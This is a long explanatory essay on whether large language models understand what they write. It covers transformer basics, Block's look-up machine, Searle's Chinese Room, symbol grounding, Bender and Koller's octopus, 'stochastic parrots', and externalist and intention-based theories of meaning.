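# Fluent language models: whether they understand what they write, and how their output depends on the facts they store

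## What does it mean to ask whether a language model understands?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. By picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process, it can write an answer, an essay or working software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their prose is grammatical, on topic and often hard to tell from an educated person's, but researchers disagree about whether the models understand what they write about or statistically imitate people who do. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement, but a good part of it comes from people using "understand" in different senses without noticing.

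### How a language model works

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a list that developers fix before training begins. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common splitting program that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which is not how a linguist would split it. Each token has a number, and the model works only with numbers. The list, or vocabulary, can contain about 100,000 tokens, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

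Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", an example from the same lecture notes, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. With invented but plausible numbers, "Berlin" might get 0.92, "a" 0.02 and "Munich" 0.001, while the other tokens share the rest. A separate rule then chooses a token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, which gives more varied text. The chosen token is added to the end of the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer passage.

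Working one token at a time sounds like a handicap, as if the model could never deal with a text as a whole. Mathematically it isn't one. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities would also have the right probabilities for whole documents, so *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats generating a document token by token as statistically equivalent to generating it all at once. Real models only approximate those probabilities.

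A language model turns a prompt into probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. A large model has billions of them. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, with the most weight on whatever is relevant. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can link "it" to "class". A feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately. The two types of layer alternate, and the vectors depend increasingly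 on context. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

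In pretraining, developers run the model over text, often trillions of words, and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that came next. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. If the token was "Berlin", the penalty is about 0.08 for a probability of 0.92 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

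The result is a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. In post-training, developers make the model usable by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. These are good replies to instructions, replies that human raters preferred and, in more recent models, problems that require written-out reasoning before the answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the popular view that post-training is a removable filter over a neutral core. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

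Lin also distinguishes three things that people confuse by calling them all the model's "memory". Information can be in the weights, as a lossy compression of the training text, in the passage the model is currently continuing, or in outside files and databases that a product copies into that passage. When a chatbot uses your name in its tenth reply, this is normally because the name appears earlier in the conversation, not because its weights have changed.

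### Fluency, truth and competence

Text is fluent if it is grammatical, coherent and suitably worded, whether or not it is true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is as fluent as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The penalty used in pretraining does not measure truth, and it favours true continuations only to the extent that people tended to write them.

Fluency is also weak evidence of understanding, because people readily read understanding into it. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a program of a few hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program looked for key words. A sentence containing "father" would trigger a stock reply about the user's father, and a sentence with no key word might bring back something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could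 talk to it in private. Even a very simple program, then, can give people a strong impression of being understood. It doesn't follow that modern models, which are fluent over a far wider range, work by the same tricks.

Tests are better than impressions, but a model can do well on a test without having the capacity the test is meant to reveal. Cognitive scientists call that underlying capacity competence, and they call what a system does on a particular task performance. For example, a model that had only learned to match the verb to the nearest noun would do well on most simple sentences, even though it had not learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. It would fail on "The keys to the cabinet ...", where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural, so linguists use sentences of that kind to test for agreement.

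Performance can also overstate competence when the training text included the test questions or close variants of them, and understate it when a system fails for an unrelated reason, such as a confusing format. Millière and Buckner conclude that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning evidence that further findings can overturn. For example, a high mark on the bar exam is decent evidence that a law graduate can handle law, because in people the mark usually goes along with other abilities and experience. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but whether its mark goes along with the same things is an open question that can't be settled by the mark alone.

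### Does S understand T?

In *Machine understanding*, a review by researchers from philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) propose making the question more exact before trying to answer it. They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and someone who asks whether AI understands language has specified neither.

S can be a base system, meaning a general technique: "Do language models understand language?" is a question about every model of that type, including ones nobody has built. It can be a trained system, such as GPT-4 with its weights frozen. It can be an embedded system, which is a trained system with access to something outside itself, perhaps a search engine or a person who coaches it through a problem. Or S can be a distributed system, where the candidate for understanding is the whole team of model, person and tools,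 and no single member need have it. (People are used to this last idea in other settings. We ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness without supposing that some one scientist does.)

The answer can depend on whether we are asking about the model alone or the system it is part of. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genetics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The whole system answered the questions well, but we can infer little from that about how much genetics the model's weights contained. In commercial products, the model and the system are often hard to tell apart, because what looks like one model may pass queries between several, and outsiders can't always see which.

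T needs the same care, because it could be English syntax, the meaning of "strawberry" or a grieving patient's state of mind, and a system could do well with one and badly with another. What counts as understanding may also depend on the target, since understanding a programming language is probably different in kind from understanding a person.

Chen and colleagues sort the candidates for the relation into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation that mirrors how the parts of the target depend on each other. On ability-based accounts, it consists in what the system can do, such as making predictions, solving problems or answering questions about what would happen if things were different. Either kind of account can also include further requirements, such as conscious experience or a causal history that connects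 the system's states in the right way to what they are supposed to be about.

### Two programs and a falling object

The review's central example is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements: the distance fallen in one second, in two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's physics:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

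With $g$ at about 9.8 metres per second squared, the formula gives distances in a vacuum of 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. Air resistance makes a real object fall a little less far, an effect included in LOOK-UP's measurements but not in the formula. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of inputs and EQUATION on 76%.

If a test score is understanding, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. Most people will resist that, because EQUATION can answer more questions. Asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because it has no entry for that time. To cover the Moon, LOOK-UP would need a new table, but EQUATION needs only one number changed, $g$, to about 1.6. It then gives the distance for every possible time (3.2 metres after two seconds, for example), and its main inaccuracy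 disappears because the Moon has practically no air.

A defender of model-based accounts will say that EQUATION contains the dependence of distance on time and LOOK-UP doesn't. But a defender of ability-based accounts can also favour EQUATION, by counting success on new cases as the ability that matters. So the example doesn't show which family of accounts is right. It does count against the cruder but very common practice of treating the score on one fixed set of questions as understanding itself.

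Each family has a weakness. Internal structure might have no effect on what a system does. We would hesitate to say that someone understands gravitation if they kept misapplying Newton's law, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain. Tests can never fully establish an ability, because no finite set of them shows how a system will do on everything else. This is one reason why researchers who care only about abilities may still want to look inside the system.

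EQUATION's formula is, strictly speaking, false of objects falling through air, but this may count in its favour. Philosophers dispute whether understanding requires true representations. Those who think it doesn't point to idealisations like this one, which make the main relationship visible by leaving out a complication. If they are right, one system could understand something better than another while being wrong about it more often.

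Requiring a causal history can support the opposite conclusion. If LOOK-UP's entries came from real measurements, it is directly connected to real falling objects, though only to a narrow range of them. The dispute over meaning is mainly about whether text can supply this sort of connection. The best-known thought experiment in that dispute is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man produces Chinese replies by following a rule book.

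### Block's machine

A user can discover that LOOK-UP relies on a table by asking about a time that isn't in it. Block's 1981 paper describes a look-up machine whose replies would never reveal how it works. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is immense but finite, because they can type only so many strings of letters in that time. In the paper's thought experiment, a large team of programmers with unlimited patience records all the conversations in which the second party's replies are sensible. They might choose these by asking what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the user types again, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

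The machine is designed so that it always replies sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it produces is one that a programmer thought of. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so the ability to converse sensibly, however broad, is not enough. Block says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whoever built it, because its makers would not have worked out its replies beforehand. He therefore rejects the objection that his argument would credit every machine's intelligence to its programmers.

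*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the conclusion. It agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals this. If the argument is sound, I think it establishes less than people sometimes take from it.

The table example shows that a system could in principle converse sensibly without being intelligent. Nobody could build the table, so the example does not show that a system someone could build would do this.

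Language models are not such tables, because they could not store an entry for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{50}$ made sense, $10^{50}$ would remain, and a model with ten trillion weights has only $10^{13}$ numbers to store everything in. Counting what people wrote after each prompt would not work either, since most prompts have never occurred before. Wolfram (2023) makes this point about ChatGPT, which relies on something closer to similarity of meaning than to literal matching.

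Models do reproduce some training passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner note that their capacity for memorising is limited and that they demonstrably produce text absent from the training data. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists results that mathematicians and models found together in 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced in November and released in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step. No stored text contained that proof. A careful sceptic can accept all this and still hold that models succeed mainly on problems similar to ones in their training. Experiments can test this claim about how far their abilities extend.

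### "It only predicts the next token"

The objective used to train a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. Many people overlook this when they argue that developers train language models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all the models do, and nothing in them could understand. If that were right, such experiments would be unnecessary. Millière and Buckner call this reasoning the redescription fallacy. Keller and Eisenmann compare evolution, whose objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but which led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A less important problem with the argument is that it leaves out post-training, which optimises models for other things, such as helpful answers.

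Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who reduces a model to predicting tokens should stop there, since one could equally say that it only multiplies numbers. If a model's training objective justifies saying that it predicts tokens, then further training to answer questions justifies saying that it answers questions. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for play.

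Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that reducing a model to token prediction explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at describing how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to include what each model has learned. This seems right, but it leaves the main question open, and they explicitly set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning. Predicting "Berlin" reliably requires some way of storing or working out the fact, but that way could resemble either LOOK-UP or EQUATION.

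### Does understanding require consciousness?

Some people think none of this addresses the central question, because they believe understanding involves experience. This view is most persuasive for things like love or grief. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. Some philosophers extend the idea to ordinary facts. They think you can know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and still gain some understanding from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

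But the feeling of understanding is a poor guide even in people, who often feel they understand things they don't. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that experience matters only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate internal model of love without having felt it, but the understanding consists in having the model. Understanding some things would then require consciousness in practice, but this would give no reason to require it for understanding syntax or falling objects.

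Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are probably not conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on living, metabolising bodies. Others allow that a machine could be conscious but find that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. By contrast, 67% of US adults in a 2024 survey by Colombatto and Fleming attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Anyone who thinks all understanding requires conscious experience will probably conclude that models don't understand, and better test scores could not change that conclusion, because there is no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. If some understanding is possible without experience, whether models have it depends on what they can do and how they do it.

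## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Some philosophers and linguists think they can settle, without running tests, whether language models understand what they write. In pretraining, a language model receives only text. If the meanings of words aren't in the text, the model can't have learned them there, however well it writes. Most of the dispute is about whether the meanings are in the text, and so about what makes a word mean something.

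### The man in the room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of the argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He aimed it at 1970s programs that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's job in Chinese. He sits in a locked room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those he receives. He can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

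1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols by their form.
2. A person could manipulate Chinese symbols by their form well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker, without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program, whatever the program is, isn't enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the system could understand Chinese even if he doesn't. No single neuron understands Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that two systems would then share one head, and the English-speaking one would have no access to what the Chinese-speaking one understood. Searle found this absurd. He said the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers,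 while the Chinese one knows only that some squiggles follow others.

The argument relies on our sense of what could be happening in that room, and I don't think we have such a sense for language models. Searle could in principle do a model's arithmetic by hand. But if the model had 100 billion weights and needed roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, he would need more than 3,000 years to produce one token, such as "the", at one multiplication a second. Intuitions about a man leafing through a book are a poor guide to whether a process like that involves understanding, whether they suggest that it does or that it doesn't.

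The remark about hamburgers is harder to dismiss, because the computer may lack a link to actual hamburgers. One could try to supply that link by putting the computer in a robot with a camera. Searle replied that the camera would only give him more symbols. He added that anyone who suggests the robot has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since they are also asking for causal relations with the world.

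### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treated the missing link between words and the world as a problem in its own right. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would look up one string of characters, find another, look that up, and go in circles forever. Grounding is whatever would get them out of the circle by connecting words to the things they are about.

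1. A system that has only symbols can explain each symbol only by means of other symbols.
2. Symbols mean something to a system only if at least some of them connect to things in another way.
3. So to a system that has only symbols, they mean nothing.

Harnad thought only some words needed a direct connection to the things they refer to. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can read that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then pick out the first zebra they see. On this view, people can learn many meanings from text, but only after they have learned some another way.

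Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argued in 2021 that that first part needn't go through any particular sense, and cited the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. In lecture slides, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects that he cannot show that models resemble people, who have inner lives and relationships, and that the comparison demeans Deafblind people. A simpler objection is that Keller learned language through touch, so her case shows that a person can do without sight and hearing, but not that a mind can do without all the senses at once.

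Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages he composes by brainwave. Somehow he becomes good at it, and one day he writes "Get me out of here!" They expect most people would say that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and that his words are about the world. If so, Harnad's second premise may still be true, with the connection it requires running through other people rather than through one's own senses and actions. I find the example persuasive up to a point, but Izzy has a human brain, and we may be crediting him with understanding because of that.

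### The octopus

Bender and a fellow computational linguist, Alexander Koller, aimed the argument at language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They start from a definition. Let $E$ be the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of things people intend to communicate. Meaning is then a relation between the two,

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

which is to say a set of pairs $(e, i)$, and to understand an expression $e$ is to recover the intent $i$ behind it. The intents concern something outside language. If I ask you to open the window, you have to get from my words to a window.

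In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with praising the idea. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

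1. To understand language is to get from expressions to intents, which concern things outside language.
2. Training text contains the expressions without the intents or the things.
3. The expressions alone don't determine which intents go with them.
4. So a system that learns only from text can't learn to understand language.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only by overhearing two people chat cannot help when one of them asks how to fend off a bear. The example is meant to show that a lack of understanding would affect behaviour, and as a prediction about language models this has failed. Models train on trillions of words, far more than the octopus overheard, including many about bears, and a present-day chatbot can give sensible advice about one. Bender and Koller also claimed in the same paper that a model trained purely on text could not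 complete "Three plus five equals".

The definition doesn't depend on the bear example, so a defender can still say that a system that gives good advice without connecting words to actual bears doesn't understand. The weak point is then the third premise. People write to be understood, and they explain themselves, correct each other and describe what they are looking at, so text contains a lot of evidence about what its writers meant. Mandelkern and Linzen cite an argument by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that models learn to represent communicative intentions because doing so helps them predict the next word. A sceptic will answer that a representation learned from text is only more symbols, which is the problem Harnad illustrated with his dictionary.

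In her lecture slides on the 2020 paper, Bender cites evidence that children need interaction to learn a language and do not learn one from television or radio alone. This is weaker support than it looks. Television supplies pictures along with the words, so the lack of anything outside language to match the words to can't fully explain why children don't learn from it. The finding is also about how infants learn. Models are trained on vastly more words than any child hears, and could be learning in some other way.

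### What "stochastic parrot" means

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mostly about the energy that training uses, prejudice in text from the web, and datasets too large for anyone to document. They also argue, from Bender and Koller's premise that training data is only form, that models don't understand language even when they do well on tests meant to require understanding. They use the phrase at the end of a discussion of why people still find meaning in what models write. There they describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part. They add that a model's text can't have communicative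 intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

The argument that meaning can't be learned from text alone mixes a point about definitions with a prediction. If meaning requires an intent, and a program can't have one, then there is nothing to test. But researchers can examine a system trained on text to find out whether it has formed a model of the world.

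The phrase has since come loose from the sentence, and people who use it can mean quite different things by it:

- A model strings words together according to how often they have followed each other. This was true of older programs that counted short word sequences. It isn't true of transformers, and the 2021 paper itself distinguishes the two.
- A model doesn't reason, or its apparent skill collapses on unfamiliar problems. This is a claim for experiments to decide.
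- A model can't revise its beliefs, because its weights stay fixed in use.
- Nobody is answerable for what a model writes. Bender and colleagues do suggest accountability for the truth of an utterance as a mark of real communicative intent. A model could be right about everything and still fail by this standard.
- A model has no goals of its own.
- A model isn't conscious.
- A model's words have no connection to the things they are supposed to be about.

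Only the last of these claims is about grounding. People often treat evidence against one of them as evidence against all of them, and a defender who loses on one can switch to another without anyone noticing.

Bender restated the position in a Medium post in May 2026, calling the phrase a description and not a hypothesis. An interview with Bender in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025) treats it as a metaphor. Evidence can still count against a description, since a description can be inaccurate. Bender also allows that models trained on images as well as text may meet the 2020 definition "in an extremely thin way", because they map language to something outside it. This concession is important because it makes grounding a matter of degree, and many chatbots now take images.

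Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, limited the phrase differently in a 2026 blog post. Mitchell applies it to language models but not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and defends it as a warning against assuming that human-like text must come from a human-like process. A critic could accept that warning and still think the phrase is out of date. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the term described models that had learned only to predict text, when fine-tuning was just beginning, and that those models were nothing like today's.

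### Words with a history

So far the sceptics have assumed that words can connect to the world only through the speaker's experience, skills or knowledge. Many philosophers of language abandoned this assumption in the 1970s, after work by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On their view, called externalism, what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply the idea to models by comparing two cases. In one, ants at a picnic happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants aren't wrong about anyone, but Luke is wrong about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. Luke's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano.

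Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name "Peano" goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano himself. His knowledge can't explain the difference, because the only sentence he has read about Peano was false. If his beliefs determined whom he refers to, his "Peano" would refer to Gödel, who fits the description.

Putnam's examples extend this beyond names. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. Experts settle what the word applies to, and everyone else relies on them. Putnam also describes Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical make-up, XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, speakers on both would have had the same beliefs about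 what they called "water", but their words would have referred to different liquids because each word's history began with a different liquid.

If a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then repeats it, the sceptic says that the model has had access only to the form of the words. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words have a history of use, which fixes what they refer to even if the user can't trace it. The main question is then whether a model belongs to the linguistic community. They don't claim to have proved that it does, but they think the way chatbots interact with people makes them more like Luke than like the ants.

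If they are right, sceptics can no longer infer that a model has no connection with the world because it was trained only on text. But this would not show that models understand. Luke refers to Peano while understanding next to nothing about him. Externalism makes reference easy to achieve, so the fact that a speaker refers to something is little evidence that they understand it.

### Does a word need someone who means it?

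Kripke added a condition that poses a problem for language models. When I pick up a name from other people, it keeps its reference only if I intend to use it as they did. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to my pet aardvark, my word no longer refers to the emperor.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have their meanings on a given occasion only because of what a speaker intends, that models don't have such intentions, and that what models write therefore has no meaning. They use ambiguous sentences to show that meaning depends on intention. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that the object is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Yet most of us would judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention decides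 what "bat" meant, even when the circumstances favour another reading. They then generalise, arguing that any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which one it belongs to.

The intentions they require are simple enough for children to have. An intention can be implicit; Sita has one if her thought about a flying animal leads her to say "bat". They argue that models lack even this, because a model assigns the same vector to "bat" whichever kind of bat is meant, and cannot distinguish vectors that stand for words from vectors that stand for amino acids or the brain activity of a fish.

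The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. In later layers, context separates the two senses, as in Keller and Eisenmann's example of the same word. A state that differs between the two senses and affects what the model writes next is at least the kind of thing Hattiangadi and Schoubye say is absent, although it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

Other philosophers accept that models lack intentions but deny that reference requires them. Millière and Buckner describe two such replies. Koch (2025) argues that the purpose of Kripke's condition was to keep later uses of a word consistent with earlier ones, and that a model's design achieves this because developers build models to reproduce patterns of past usage. Pepp (2025) rejects the condition entirely, arguing that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.

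A third answer is that a model's text can get its meaning from human text, much as a photocopied biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare although the copier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call such meaning derivative, because it depends on an original that somebody wrote and meant. But models also write sentences nobody has written before. To show that these can have derivative meaning too, Lederman and Mahowald compare two simple programs. One draws single words at random from human text. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word may refer, but the string as a whole means nothing. The other takes a human sentence and swaps in a new name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, so it must mean something, and it does because the program reliably preserves the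 structure of the original. They suggest that language models preserve intelligibility, since they train on text that people can understand and reliably produce more of it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute this by imagining another community, which speaks English*, a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but entirely different meanings. A model trained on English* text would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English and write exactly the same things, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. I don't think this follows. English* text is intelligible to people who speak English*, and so is whatever the model writes after training on it. The example changes what the words mean but not whether they are intelligible. It does show that nothing inside the model determines whether its words have their English or English* meanings.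 This won't trouble an externalist, because the same is true of people on Earth and Twin Earth.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models' outputs can be useful even if they are meaningless, because readers pretend that they mean something. Asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot writes that a bat can, and we read "bat" as the animal because that makes the sentence relevant and true. They call the meaning we supply "ersatz meaning" and accept that people gain knowledge through it. Oddly, their view implies that a chatbot that writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney has not, strictly speaking, said anything false, because the sentence is false only on the reading we give it.

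### Names that nobody used before

Lederman and Mahowald then challenge the photocopier comparison themselves, because models can apparently coin names. If asked to draw an animal out of keyboard characters and name its parts, a model may invent a word for the left ear and use it consistently from then on. Nobody had ever used that word for that ear, so there is no original use from which its meaning could derive.

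The easy explanation is that the model meant the word to stand for the ear. Lederman and Mahowald connect this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count invented names as evidence that models have intentions. An explanation without intentions is possible, but it is more complicated and predicts less. Pepp suggests a middle course, in which a model needs only a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, not full beliefs and intentions.

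How persuasive you find this argument should depend on what you think of Block's look-up machine. Its conversation would also be easy to explain by supposing that it had beliefs and wanted to be agreeable, but it has no beliefs or wants. Anyone who accepts this already thinks that a good explanation of behaviour isn't enough to show that something has beliefs, and will want to know what happens inside the model when it uses the invented word.

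### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), explain meaning without relying on reference. "Justice" means something although you can't point at it, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although none exist. Drawing on conceptual role semantics, they argue that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts: what follows from it, what counts for or against it, and what it rules out. People use these relations whenever they write, so text is rich evidence for them, and a model could learn them without encountering any objects.

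Logical words suit the theory best. From "A" and "B" you may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" you may infer either half. Arguably someone who reliably reasons in this way means "and" by "and", and there is nothing more to know. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the pattern turns up where there is no meaning at all. An AND-gate in a circuit gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high:

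| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

The gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, so it computes "and" if "high" stands for true, but "or" if "high" stands for false. The wiring doesn't determine which of the two it computes. Similarly, the pattern amounts to "and" only if whatever fills its blanks is already true or false, and whether a model's sentences are true or false is the question in dispute.

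A defender can answer that words in a language have thousands of links to other words, which rule out most reinterpretations. But the links still allow all the words to be reinterpreted together, as in English*. The possible interpretations would narrow further if the network of words resembled the structure of the world so closely that only one matching between them fit. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued something like this, citing evidence that the vectors of language models have nearly the same layout as spaces of perceptual and physical properties. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think their objection applies to his argument too.

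Some other difficulties aren't specific to language models. If meaning depends on the whole network, then changing any belief threatens to change the meaning of every word, and two people who disagree about anything might never mean the same thing by their words. Block, who helped to develop the theory, doubted that a conceptual role is itself a meaning rather than something that helps to determine one. In his version, conceptual roles also begin with perception and end in action, and a text-only model neither perceives nor acts in any ordinary sense. Millière and Buckner's main doubt is whether statistical links between words are inferential roles at all. Inference is subject to a standard of correctness, and it isn't clear that next-token prediction supplies one.

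### Can post-training supply the missing link?

Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2025), think that a later stage of training does supply a standard. Their starting point is a puzzle about what a signal represents. A frog has a nerve signal that makes it snap at flies, and sometimes a bee triggers it. We want to say that the frog mistook the bee for a fly. But if the signal is about whatever causes it, then it is about anything that is either a fly or a bee, and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution is that the signal is about flies because its *function* is to detect them. On this view, evolution kept the signal because it helped the frog's ancestors catch flies, so a frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake.

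Training is also a history of selection, but pretraining selects for success at predicting text. If the author of a web page wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then "Sydney" is the right prediction on that page, and an internal state that helps produce it is performing its function. In post-training, human raters compare answers and prefer "Canberra" because Canberra *is* the capital. This strengthens states that lead to true answers and weakens others. Mollo and Millière conclude that such states can acquire the function of carrying information about the world, which makes them capable of being wrong about it. This implies that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for that function, so a text-only chatbot could have it and a model trained on millions of pictures could lack it.

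Sceptics have several possible answers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that fine-tuning is just more token prediction, with people supplying the "correct" continuation. I think this misses the point, which concerns why people count a continuation as correct. Schüle (2024) gives a better answer in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, arguing that post-training controls a model's output without much altering its internal representations, and that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with words without it. Fine-tuning does change the weights, as Lin stresses, but perhaps only a little. A theory that rests on selection doesn't need a large change, though. Feathers may have kept birds' ancestors warm before they were any use for flight, and they acquired a new function when selection began to favour them for a new reason.

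Another objection worries me more. Raters can't check everything, so they reward answers that seem true to them. Perhaps the function of the states in question is therefore to track what raters will accept. It would then be unclear whether the states represent what is true or what is convincing, just as it was unclear whether the frog's states represent flies or bees. The objection is weakest where a computer does the checking, as it can for a proof or a piece of code, and strongest for the claims about the wider world that grounding was supposed to explain.

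### Which premise each side needs

The verdict on a model depends heavily on which of these accounts of meaning one starts from.

| What meaning requires | Base model trained on text | Chatbot after post-training on text |
|---|---|---|
| More than any program can supply (Searle) | No | No |
| A pairing of words with something outside language (Bender and Koller) | No | No, though thinly yes if images are added |
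| A speaker's intention, at least an implicit one (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | No | No |
| A history of use that leads back to the thing (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Yes, if the model belongs to the linguistic community | Yes, on the same condition |
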